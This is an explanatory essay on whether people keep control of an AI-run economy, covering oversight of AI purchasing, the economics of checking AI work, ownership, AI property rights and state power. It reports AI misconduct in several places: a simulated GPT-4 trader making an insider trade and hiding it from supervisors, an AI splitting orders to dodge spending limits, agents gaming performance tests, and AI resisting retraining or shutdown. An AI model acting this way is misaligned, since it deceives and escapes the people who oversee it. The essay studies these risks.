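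Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Signs that people had actually acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret a message may never tell the AI.

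These figures depend on an AI model's judgement. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. In the study, users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This fits Oberman's assumption that dependence can win approval, though it does not show that one causes the other.

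In a company, approval is supposed to catch errors. Whether it does depends partly on who is better at the task, the person or the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update their 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. The 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

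The update covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and finds the same pattern. People with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to put an average person ahead of about 70% of those working without AI. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The margin of error around 0.35 includes the earlier figure, so this does not show that teamwork has got worse since 2024.

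*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. That drop of four percentage points from the AI's own score could arise if people overruled the AI in 20 cases out of 100, correcting 8 of its mistakes but replacing 12 of its right answers with wrong ones. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that losses were more common in decisions and gains were more common in creative work. Collaboration also helped more when the person alone did better than the AI.

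Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, so dividing the work seems to help. The company might have its buyer visit factories and negotiate while the AI compares prices, instead of asking the buyer to repeat the AI's comparison. This finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The averages also come from published experiments with many different tasks, so they cannot predict what one buyer would add.

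### Approval becomes routine

Suppose 1 in 200 draft orders contains a serious error. A buyer who approves every order unread will be right 99.5% of the time and will finish early. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists ways that human checkers fail, including becoming less vigilant after many accurate outputs and not stepping in when the AI meets an unfamiliar case. As the AI improves, the buyer also gets less practice at spotting its mistakes.

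The company could add fake orders with known errors and record how many the buyer catches. If the buyer catches few, the company could allow more time for each check, hire more people, or conclude that the check is worthless and drop it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why dropping checks can be profitable. AI makes acting cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but checking still needs experienced people. They write the cost of checking a task as:

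cost of checking = w × t / S

The model includes the price of an expert's time (w), the time until the true result appears (t), and the expert's experience (S). The time t varies by task. A compressor of the wrong size is obvious on delivery, but a supplier's weak finances might take three years to show, and until then someone has to answer for the risk. Automating a task is safe in this model when the AI costs less than a person and checking its work costs less than the company is willing to spend on checking. Tasks that AI can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check fall into what the paper calls the runaway risk zone.

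Suppose a buyer's work on an order costs $100, an AI does the same work for $1, and a proper check costs $50. Checking used to raise the cost of an order from $100 to $150. With the AI, checking raises the cost from $1 to $51, so almost all of the cost is now the check.

Suppose also that 1 unchecked order in 100 has a hidden fault that causes $20,000 of damage, and that a check would catch it. Each check prevents $200 of damage on average, so a company that bears all the damage will pay $50 for the check. But if customers and others bear 80% of it, skipping the check costs the company only $40 on average. Over 10,000 orders, the company gains $100,000 by not checking, while customers and others lose $1.6 million. A rival that checks its orders has higher costs and may lose business. Checking saves the company money once it bears more than a quarter of the damage, which is why Catalini and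 colleagues see legal liability and compulsory insurance as ways to discourage companies from skipping checks.

Checking may also become more expensive over time, because people learn to judge work by doing it. In the model, people's experience levels off at their yearly practice divided by the rate at which experience fades. If AI takes over three quarters of that practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by three quarters, and a check costs four times as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The corrections senior staff make can also become training data for the systems that replace them.

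A company can use a second AI to check the first, but the two may share blind spots. If an independent checker misses 10% of faults, 10 out of 100 will get through. If the checker shares the first system's blind spot on half of the faults and misses 10% of the rest, 55 will get through, although the company's records will show that every order passed a check.

Earlier, Restrepo's model implied that a fully automated economy would do about as well without human workers. Catalini and colleagues reply that it would do worse, because AI's output is worth little if nobody can tell whether it meets people's needs. Their case is strongest for work with delayed or hard-to-measure results. They accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce, and that better monitoring tools could make other work easier to check. They assume, rather than measure, how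 often AI checkers share blind spots, so AI could still turn out to check some work better than people can.

### AI acts within limits

If approvals almost never change an order, the company has a reason to require them only for large orders. Suppose 9,000 of its 10,000 orders are below $20,000 and account for $30 million of its $100 million in spending. Letting the AI place these orders without approval would give it 90% of the decisions but control over only 30% of the spending. Another 900 orders, worth $40 million, are between $20,000 and $200,000, so raising the limit to $200,000 would give the AI 99% of the decisions and control over 70% of the spending.

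The need to act quickly pushes the limit up. If a supplier offers a discount that lasts ten minutes, a company that waits for a person to decide will lose it to one that doesn't. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck, and that people then lose the ability to intervene because they get so little practice. The paper is mainly about government and supports its argument with simulations, so it describes a possible mechanism but doesn't show how often this happens.

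Limits also work only if they cover what the company cares about. An AI with a $20,000 limit could split a $60,000 purchase into four orders of $15,000. An AI told to minimise cost could buy everything from the cheapest supplier and leave the company without parts when that supplier's factory floods. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2023 simulation in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, made an illegal insider trade and hid the real reason from its supervisors without being told to deceive them.

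The company can cap total spending, keep records that the AI cannot alter, and let a person stop orders at any time. Insurers might insist on these controls, which cost much less than having a person approve every order. People keep real influence through them as long as someone understands the records and the company can still buy parts when the AI is off.

### AI sets the options

Managers may keep making large decisions long after AI has taken over the small ones. Suppose the company wants a new long-term compressor supplier. The AI narrows 200 candidates to three and forecasts the cost and reliability of each. The managers debate for a week and choose one. Their choice among the three is real, but the AI excluded the other 197 and wrote the forecasts they relied on.

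The replacement test described earlier gives a mixed result here. A new group of managers might choose a different supplier from the list, so the final choice depends on people. But even managers with quite different aims would choose one of the same three suppliers, unless they knew enough to ask for a different list.

This stage results from the amount of information involved. Nobody has time to study 200 suppliers, and the buyers who used to know them may have left. Past choices also narrow the options. If the AI has let other contracts lapse for five years, those suppliers may have closed or found other customers. Switching off the AI would let managers decide again, but it would not bring those suppliers back. In Oberman's model, neither resets nor caps can reverse this kind of loss.

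To keep some control, managers could set the selection criteria before they see any names, and occasionally pay someone to prepare a list without the AI. If that list included good suppliers that the AI had left out, managers would know they were losing options by relying on it. A second AI system could prepare the list more cheaply, but it might overlook the same suppliers as the first.

### The case that people stay in charge

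In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much slower change that leaves people in control. As the law review site Jotwell explains, the word "normal" is meant as a contrast to the extraordinary claims some people make about AI. It doesn't mean unimportant, since Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet.

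Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own pace. In Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are an example of invention, AI code editors are products built on them, and people making simple apps with those editors are early adopters. A model that does well on tests may be far from a product a company can rely on. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can technically do, because organisations, institutions and regulators change slowly.

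They also expect work to change rather than disappear. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, describes their essay as placing control mainly with people and organisations, and as predicting that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. The refrigerator company's buyer would spend less time choosing compressors and more time setting limits, investigating failures and deciding what the AI may do next. Companies have a commercial reason to keep this control, since they have to pay for any wrong parts their AI orders.

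On this view, people can delegate many decisions to AI and still keep control. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decision-making of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. The post questions whether such a change is "normal", because people who lost physical work to machines could move to mental work, and it is unclear where they would go if AI took over that too. A supporter could answer that executives already delegate most decisions to staff and still control their companies through goals, budgets and dismissals. That answer holds only if executives can tell when the AI is performing badly, an ability that Catalini and colleagues expect to become scarce.

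oliviahelens, who wrote the critical response, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first without following the path of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to this kind of criticism in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say that the core of their thesis is an account of how AI and society affect each other, not a prediction of particular effects. They also reject scenarios of very sudden progress and see no need to describe a world further ahead than the one in their essay. Their case for human control is therefore weakest if AI becomes better than people at supervising other AI, since they regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent and do not apply their division of labour to it.

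Evidence since April 2025 supports their account of adoption better than their caution about tests of AI's abilities. Surveys in 2026 still suggested most companies used AI in shallow ways, as Soto and colleagues reported. A paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others, described in Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Covert persuasion has had a weak effect in ordinary use, which also fits their view that success in an experiment may not carry over to everyday life.

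AI capabilities, however, have grown very quickly. The rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index are harder to dismiss than better exam scores, because the index tests AI on work that clients had paid for. This progress gives companies and regulators less time to adapt, even if it does not make them adapt faster.

Evidence on supervision is less settled. When experiments find that people working with AI make worse decisions than AI alone, companies have a reason to remove people from those decisions. But the supervisors Narayanan and Kapoor describe could set goals, watch for unusual results and change the system without approving each decision, and few of the experiments tested that kind of work. The fall in junior employment is a more direct problem for their view, because it could leave too few people with the experience to supervise well.

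Companies could supply much of the missing evidence from their own records. If supervisors regularly overrule the AI and later results show that they were right, people are still making some of the decisions. A supervisor who never overrules the AI might be overseeing an excellent system or might have stopped checking, and a company can tell which only by testing the supervisor with known errors.

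## Whether owning AI is enough to control it

A company's owners can dismiss a supervisor who has stopped checking the AI. They can also replace the AI, sell the company or shut it down. Many people therefore expect humans to stay in charge of an AI-driven economy simply by owning it. People would become rentiers, living on income from their assets, and it would not matter much that AI did the work and made the daily decisions.

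### The case that ownership is enough

Many people already depend on investments they don't understand. A retired teacher's pension fund may hold shares in a thousand companies, and the teacher could not say what most of them make. A six-year-old with a trust fund knows nothing about investing. Both still receive their income, even though the people who manage their money understand it far better than they do.

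AI could even serve owners better than human managers do. A human manager wants a salary and a bonus, and may take more without the owners noticing. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems today are the property of the companies that create them. They cannot make enforceable contracts, and their owners may delete them or take whatever they earn. If engineers could also build AI that reliably tried to do what its owners wanted, the usual conflict between owners and managers would disappear.

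But ownership alone does not protect the six-year-old. Suppose a trustee manages $1 million for the child and secretly takes $100,000. An auditor may notice the missing money, and a court can order the trustee to repay it. The child's relatives can move the rest to a rival firm. The trustee also has selfish reasons to be honest, such as keeping a licence and attracting future clients. The child, once grown up, can compare the trust's returns with those of similar funds. All of these protections require somebody who understands the trustee's work and can act on what they find.

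If the trustee, the auditor and the family's financial adviser were all AI systems, courts could keep working, because legal rights do not depend on who manages the money. But a judge who could not follow the accounts would need another AI system to explain them.

Competition between managers would still help if the AI systems were really different. But rival advisers that run on the same model can share blind spots, just as a company's AI checkers can, so a second opinion might add very little.

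A trustee shares some interests with the client, partly because the trustee can go to prison and has to live in the same society. An AI system's goals come from its training, so they might be much closer to the owner's than a trustee's are, or much further away.

The owner's judgement is probably the weakest protection. A trust that earns 8% a year turns $1 million into about $4.7 million in 20 years. A good manager who earned 12% would have turned it into about $9.6 million. The owner sees a healthy gain in both cases. Comparing the trust with a public index would show the owner the missing $5 million, but only if other funds were earning 12%.

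### When AI diverts its owner's resources

The economist Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an owner who keeps formal authority over an AI agent but cannot enforce how it uses the computing capacity it receives. The agent divides this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering working software. It values both the company's profit and its own test score. If it diverts any capacity, it does so up to the point where:

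m × P = ψ / (b₀ + b)

P is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, and m is the fraction of profit the company can expect to keep after accidents. The diverted capacity is b, ψ measures how much the agent values its score, and b₀ is a constant that affects how quickly further diversion loses its appeal.

If P is 2, m is 1, ψ is 30 and b₀ is 5, the agent diverts 10 units. If useful work becomes more profitable and P rises to 2.5, it diverts only 7. If P stays at 2 but people expect accidents to destroy a fifth of profits, m falls to 0.8 and the agent diverts about 14. In the full model, P also changes with the amount of useful work.

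Market prices give owners some protection. When AI agents across the economy divert capacity, workers have less AI capacity to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of accidents that hurt the whole economy. These accidents reduce profits but not test scores, so they make diversion more attractive. Depending on which effect is stronger, the economy can settle at a low or a high level of diversion, and sometimes both are possible.

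Part of this protection works through human wages. If firms hardly needed workers, a fall in wages would barely affect profits, so that part would mostly disappear. But the prices of goods can also discourage diversion in Pinter's model, so some protection might remain.

Owners can pay to have AI checked, but one firm's checking partly undermines another's. When every firm checks more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Pinter still finds that people can gain if firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to checking.

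To get realistic numbers, Pinter asked leading AI models for estimates, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, because the models are the kind of system whose behaviour is in question. Incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents sometimes exceed what their operators have authorised.

### The landed aristocracy

Owners might lose their position even if nobody steals from them. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares the owners of an AI economy to the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital, controlled politics and lived on rents before the Industrial Revolution. *Collections* (2020), a post on a history blog, also describes land as the main form of wealth until about 1760.

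Millidge argues that the people who owned capital before industrialisation became minor or irrelevant within 100 to 200 years, even in countries where the change was peaceful. They should have been perfectly placed to profit, because industrialisation needed huge investments in canals, factories and railways.

One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories earned more than farmland and were much easier to expand, so industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. Buying a small part of everything would not fully protect investors, because many of the fastest-growing companies are closed to outsiders or do not need their money.

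Owners also fail to capture all the value their capital creates. Suppose people own all the world's compute and rent it to independent AI agents for $10 an hour. If one agent earns $12 from an hour of compute and another earns $30, they keep $2 and $20. To take everything, the owners would have to know what each hour was worth to each agent, which is very hard when the work is new. Feudal landlords had an easier task, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield and tenants had few other places to go.

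The agents could then invest what they kept. Millidge argues that even a 1% leak, repeated over and over, would shrink the original owners' share towards zero. This is mathematically right, but the speed depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose people start with all the wealth, and lose a fixed fraction of the new wealth their capital produces each time the economy doubles:

| Fraction lost to AI | People's share after 10 doublings | People's wealth after 10 doublings |
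|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

With a 1% leak, the economy would have to double about 138 times before people's share fell to half, which may be physically impossible. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today, which would be closer to the last row. Even in that row, people end up 58 times richer. This fits Millidge's expectation that living standards could rise enormously while human control over the economy collapsed.

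Owners could also lose control long before they lose ownership. Investors who own small parts of many companies pay little attention to each, while managers concentrate on one and know it from the inside. Millidge concludes that ownership mostly protects investors from the worst abuses and gives them little say in what a company does. AI managers would know even more than human ones and act faster.

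Several readers disputed the essay's historical claims. One replied that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Some landowners also joined the new economy. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines, and families with land around London grew richer as the city spread over it. Other readers answered that Britain is a favourable example, because revolutions and land reforms ruined many landowners elsewhere.

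Neither side gave figures for what happened to a typical landed family, so it is unclear from the exchange how many moved into industry and finance and how many declined. Both claims could also be true, because a family can become much richer while its share of the country's wealth and power shrinks.

The decline of the British aristocracy is not a clean test of Millidge's theory, because it had other causes. Landowners lost income when cheap American grain arrived from the 1870s, and they lost political power as more people gained the vote. From 1894, Parliament also taxed large estates more heavily when their owners died. These events would have weakened the aristocracy even if landowners had invested perfectly in factories.

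A bigger problem for the comparison is that the industrialists were people with their own goals and bank accounts. One reader argued that with well-aligned AI, people would be like aristocrats with a share of the industrialists and workers devoted entirely to enriching them. Under current law, the $2 and the $20 in the compute example would similarly go to the people who own the AI agents, not to the agents themselves. New owners might still replace old ones, but they would all be human.

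Millidge's argument therefore applies mainly to AI systems that pursue their own goals and control their own resources. Millidge wants people to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own way. Millidge sees little commercial reason to create them, because customers want AI that follows instructions. One reader objected that employers value staff who can pursue long-term goals without supervision and will want the same from AI. Another pointed out that the aristocracy never acted as one. Each landowner could gain by backing industry, even if landowners as a class lost. Similarly, each owner of an AI system could gain by giving it more independence.

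### What economic models assume about property

In 2026, Kulveit objected more broadly that economic models of a world with AGI rely on assumptions that hold only because people run today's economy. Most models assume that property is secure. Owning something often means that a company or government lists the owner in a database, and that a state is able and willing to enforce the claim. Anyone who assumes that property will stay secure is therefore also assuming something about who will govern and who will control force. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

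Most models also assume that only people consume. If AI systems own capital and have their own goals, their spending should probably count as consumption too. An economy could then grow tenfold by building things only AI systems wanted, without any gain for people.

Copying also makes it harder to count the competitors in a market, which economists usually need to do. If 1,000 AI traders are copies of one system and share its goals, they might act as a single monopolist even though the market looks competitive. They could also split or merge, so it may be unclear how many traders there are.

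Kulveit also compares people in such an economy to five-year-olds, whose parents can change what their children want by explaining consequences or showing them something new. An owner whose AI adviser could do this might sincerely approve of everything the AI did. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, but extending that protection to adults would conflict with the usual assumption that adults know what they want.

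To illustrate the overall problem, Kulveit supposes that a forecast depends on ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. All ten will then be right only about 0.6% of the time. This treats the assumptions as independent, but several depend on whether AI systems will have goals of their own, so those are likely to be right or wrong together. A forecast can also turn out to be correct even if one of its assumptions is false. The calculation is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it does not favour the opposite prediction that people will lose their property.

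People might keep their property even if AI systems could easily take it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 US states do not seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth. They could amend the Constitution to allow it, and they would win any war. Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. If AI systems owned property too, they would have the same reason not to take people's property, even if human labour had become worthless.

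Assadi accepts that this reasoning fails in some cases. A single AI far more powerful than everyone else would not need anybody's trust. AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly might take human property without fearing each other, or they might agree to protect only property owned by AI. Mowshowitz considers this last outcome likely if people still held a lot of wealth but had little power.

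One of Assadi's own examples supports Mowshowitz. President Andrew Jackson's administration took the Cherokees' land despite earlier treaties. Assadi calls this a mistake because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises. But property rights among white Americans survived. A powerful group can therefore take outsiders' property and still respect property rights among its own members.

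Assadi expects a better outcome if many different AI systems develop gradually inside organisations that also include people, because there would then be no obvious line between an AI side and a human side. This depends on how fast AI progresses. In an essay last edited in January 2026, Assadi gives only a 5–10% chance of an explosion in AI abilities driven by software alone. METR later found that one company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That makes it less safe to assume gradual progress, though it does not show that such an explosion has begun.

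### Companies run by AI

The most direct way for AI to hold property is through a company, since companies can already own things, sign contracts and sue. Existing law limits this. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human.

Argentina may go further. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May to create a new type of company for AI-operated businesses. But the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026).

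The proposal was still a bill in late September, when experts warned in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) that it would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". El Mostrador's version of the story adds that Milei had just promised AI companies limited liability. Limited liability matters for control because an investor who can lose only $1,000 has much less reason to watch what the AI does than a promoter who could lose their house.

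*How to Count AIs* contains a more detailed proposal, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI would run. It is meant to solve the problem of identifying which AI system is responsible for an action. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. It starts 17 copies of itself, which consult AI systems from other companies, and one of them connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the AI systems no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

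Each A-corp would have an identifiable human owner and a unique digital certificate. A contract or payment would have no legal effect without the certificate, so investigators could trace every valid one to an owner. Courts could also punish the A-corp itself. If it held $5 million and had to pay $2 million in damages, the AI running it would have less to spend on compute, so it would have a reason to be careful even if it cared nothing for the law.

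The AI managers would also have to share the certificate carefully, because another AI with different goals could use it to take everything. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of money, so the survivors should have stable goals. *How to Count AIs* predicts that these goals will generally match those of the senior AI managers. People could then own an A-corp entirely, receive its profits and sometimes answer for the harm it causes, but have little say in the goals it pursues.

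The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would rather ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. Such businesses might also move to whichever country regulated them least. Supporters of A-corps reply that governments could impose rules on AIs as a condition of access to US markets or computing capacity.

Another objection is that AI companies could shield people from blame. Brakel (2026) argues in *Should AIs be people too?* that a firm could create a separate AI entity, let it take risks that the firm would avoid, and let it fail when something went wrong. If an A-corp with $10,000 caused $1 million of damage, the victims could recover at most 1% of the damage from it. They would get more only if the owner was also liable, and the owner might not be liable if they could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

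Brakel also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that companies with no human behind them could become the world's most successful, lobbying politicians and suing people. A-corps would always have a human owner, but that would offer little protection if the owner did not understand what the company was doing. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% said advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights.

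### Property rights for AI as protection for people

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI should be able to own property because this would make people safer. Their argument starts with an AI whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. The owner wants to retrain it or shut it down, and the AI has a reason to resist, since either would stop it from achieving its goals. They represent the conflict with these payoffs:

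| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People get more by attacking whatever the AI does, and the AI gets more by attacking whatever people do. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

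A law against deleting AI would not reliably solve the problem. It would burden people and give them little in return, so an AI might expect them to abandon the law later. Trade, by contrast, benefits both sides. An AI might, for example, invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. For this to work, the AI would need the right to make enforceable contracts, own what it earned and sue anyone who damaged it or its property.

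In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful surprise attack. Peace is then worth more than war to both sides, provided nobody knows in advance when the trading will end.

This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing future gains less would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3/d, which is more than the 5,000 prize for attacking only if d is below 0.06%. At a 5% annual discount, the total is nearly 60,000 with 1,000 trades a year, which makes peace far more valuable than attacking, but only 60 with one trade a year. The model also keeps the prize fixed, although trade would make both sides richer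 and leave more to seize.

War remains possible even when trade is very valuable, because a side that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by waiting. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think legal rights could help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

Trade also requires people to have something that AI wants. An AI short of compute might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need AI chips to live. An AI short of energy might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive. And an AI that could win a war with almost no losses would have little reason to trade at all. Assadi's argument does not require people to have something AI wants, because AI systems that fear for their own property could respect human property without needing human labour. Assadi adds that if AI systems could demand wages, companies would have to train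 ones that willingly paid back their development costs, giving them another reason to solve alignment.

Property could also make AI more dangerous. An AI that would probably lose a conflict might use its earnings to buy weapons or more computing power until it could win. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make its rights conditional on it not using its wealth to become better able to harm people. They also think that giving AI rights to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private would probably make people less safe. Brakel doubts that penalties can work, because nobody knows whether a fine or the threat of being switched off would affect an AI the way a fine or prison affects a person. Salib and Goldstein reply that penalties need only interfere with the AI's goals, whether or not it feels anything.

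They conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because without rights the kind of AI they are worried about would almost certainly attack. This depends on their assumption that people can neither build AI that accepts correction nor keep AI weak enough to control. If people can do either, they have little need to grant property rights in exchange for peace, and doing so would have a large downside. The AI agents in Millidge's example could then legally keep and invest their $2 and $20, and people would no longer be the only owners.

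## Political and military power when states need fewer people

People rely on states to enforce their property rights, so their wealth in an AI-driven economy would depend on how states treated people whose work they no longer needed.

One well-known theory suggests that states would treat people worse if they needed fewer of them. In this theory, people won political rights in exchange for the taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday obedience that rulers needed.

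### Rights as a bargain

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Tilly compared European rulers of recent centuries to people running protection rackets. Rulers needed money and men for their wars, and had to get both from populations that could resist. Where ordinary people resisted hard, rulers made concessions, such as guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly's later work to argue similarly that states had a reason to educate people and let them vote because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

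Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich elite gave poor people the vote because it feared revolution. Paying them off would seem cheaper, since poor voters could be expected to tax the rich, but poor people would not have believed a promise of future payments.

An example with made-up numbers shows how their model works. The poor are 80% of the population and earn 5 each, while the rich earn 30 each, so the average income is 10. The highest workable tax is 40%, because above that people would switch to work that the state cannot tax. The revenue is shared equally, so a poor person pays 2, receives 4 and ends up with 7. A revolution would destroy half the economy and divide the rest among the poor, giving each of them 6.25. The poor therefore prefer democracy with this tax to revolution, and revolution to staying at 5.

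The elite could try to keep power by paying the tax only in years when a revolt was possible. If that were one year in five, the poor would receive 7 now but 5 in most later years. With each year counting 5% less than the one before, this is worth about 5.5 a year, so they would revolt. Giving them the vote prevents this because the vote is hard to take back. If a revolt were possible in four years out of five, the payments would be worth about 6.6 a year, enough for the elite to prevent a revolt without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this surprising result to explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, created a welfare state instead of widening the vote.

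AI could change the bargain by making revolution harder. In the example, once a revolution would destroy more than 60% of the economy, the poor would get less than 5 from it. The elite would then have no reason to offer the poor payments or votes.

The history fits the theory fairly well. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Income inequality in England and Wales fell from a Gini coefficient of 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, and taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that after revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms.

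Elites may also have extended the vote because their values changed, because rival factions among them wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they consider the threat of revolution the main reason poorer men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The cause matters for AI because rights that came from changed values could survive even if people lost their bargaining power.

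### What states get from people

States' dependence on people is easiest to measure in taxes. The US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year, with 49% coming from personal income tax, 35% from payroll taxes and 11% from corporate income tax. Some of the personal income tax falls on dividends and other income from capital. If wages account for about two-thirds of that tax, roughly their share of the income people report, then about two-thirds of federal revenue comes from taxing work.

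A government could replace this revenue by taxing AI companies. No single worker can bargain with the government by threatening to stop paying taxes, because there are more than 150 million others. But if ten companies paid most of the taxes, each could demand a great deal in return.

Soldiers and police can refuse orders. A government that tells troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that the troops' relatives may be in it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that there is a limit to how badly governments can mistreat the groups from which they recruit security forces, because those forces could overthrow them or stand aside while someone else did. AI could remove this limit by operating weapons, and could make protest harder by predicting where it will start.

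Armies are still a long way from running without people. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) reports that militaries already use lethal AI-controlled drones, but that fully autonomous military robots are not yet widely used in combat. It also describes research in which people bypassed the safety limits of commercial robots run by language models. A ruler with a robot army would therefore worry less about mutiny and more about hacking. The ruler would still need people to build, repair and program the robots, though far fewer than an army needs now, and each would be harder to replace.

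Even when the rules are strict, officials and judges use human judgment to decide how they apply to each case. AI systems would be cheaper and more consistent, and if a government could control them, they would not take bribes or build up power of their own. Citizens might get better services and less crime. But an official who thinks an order is wrong can delay it, leak it or resign, while an obedient AI system would do none of these. Even if people kept the top positions, they could find it hard to review what the AI had done, especially if AI had also drafted the laws.

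Finally, governments depend on people complying willingly. Suppose evading a tax saves $1,000 and getting caught costs $10,000. If human inspectors can check only 2% of people, the expected fine is $200, so evasion is profitable and the government relies on most people being honest. If AI can check 20%, the expected fine is $2,000, which is more than evasion saves, so the government no longer needs to rely on honesty.

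States may not stop depending on people in all four ways at once. Profits from AI could replace taxes on wages long before robots could replace soldiers. A government could then ignore unemployed people without losing revenue, but it would still have to recruit its army from them and their families.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI to income from oil. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people partly because they need them, in this case for taxes or profits. A government funded by oil needs only enough roads, ports and workers to sell the oil. Drago and Laine think AI that replaces workers would put every government and large company in the same position.

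Schools show how the incentive changes. Suppose a government spends $100,000 educating a child, who then earns an extra $1 million over a lifetime and pays 30% of it in tax. The government gets back $300,000. If competition from AI cuts the extra earnings to $100,000, it gets back only $30,000. Drago and Laine argue that the government would then have no financial reason to pay for human teachers, even though parents might still want them.

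They expect the effect of AI to be stronger than that of oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices. As a warning sign, they suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

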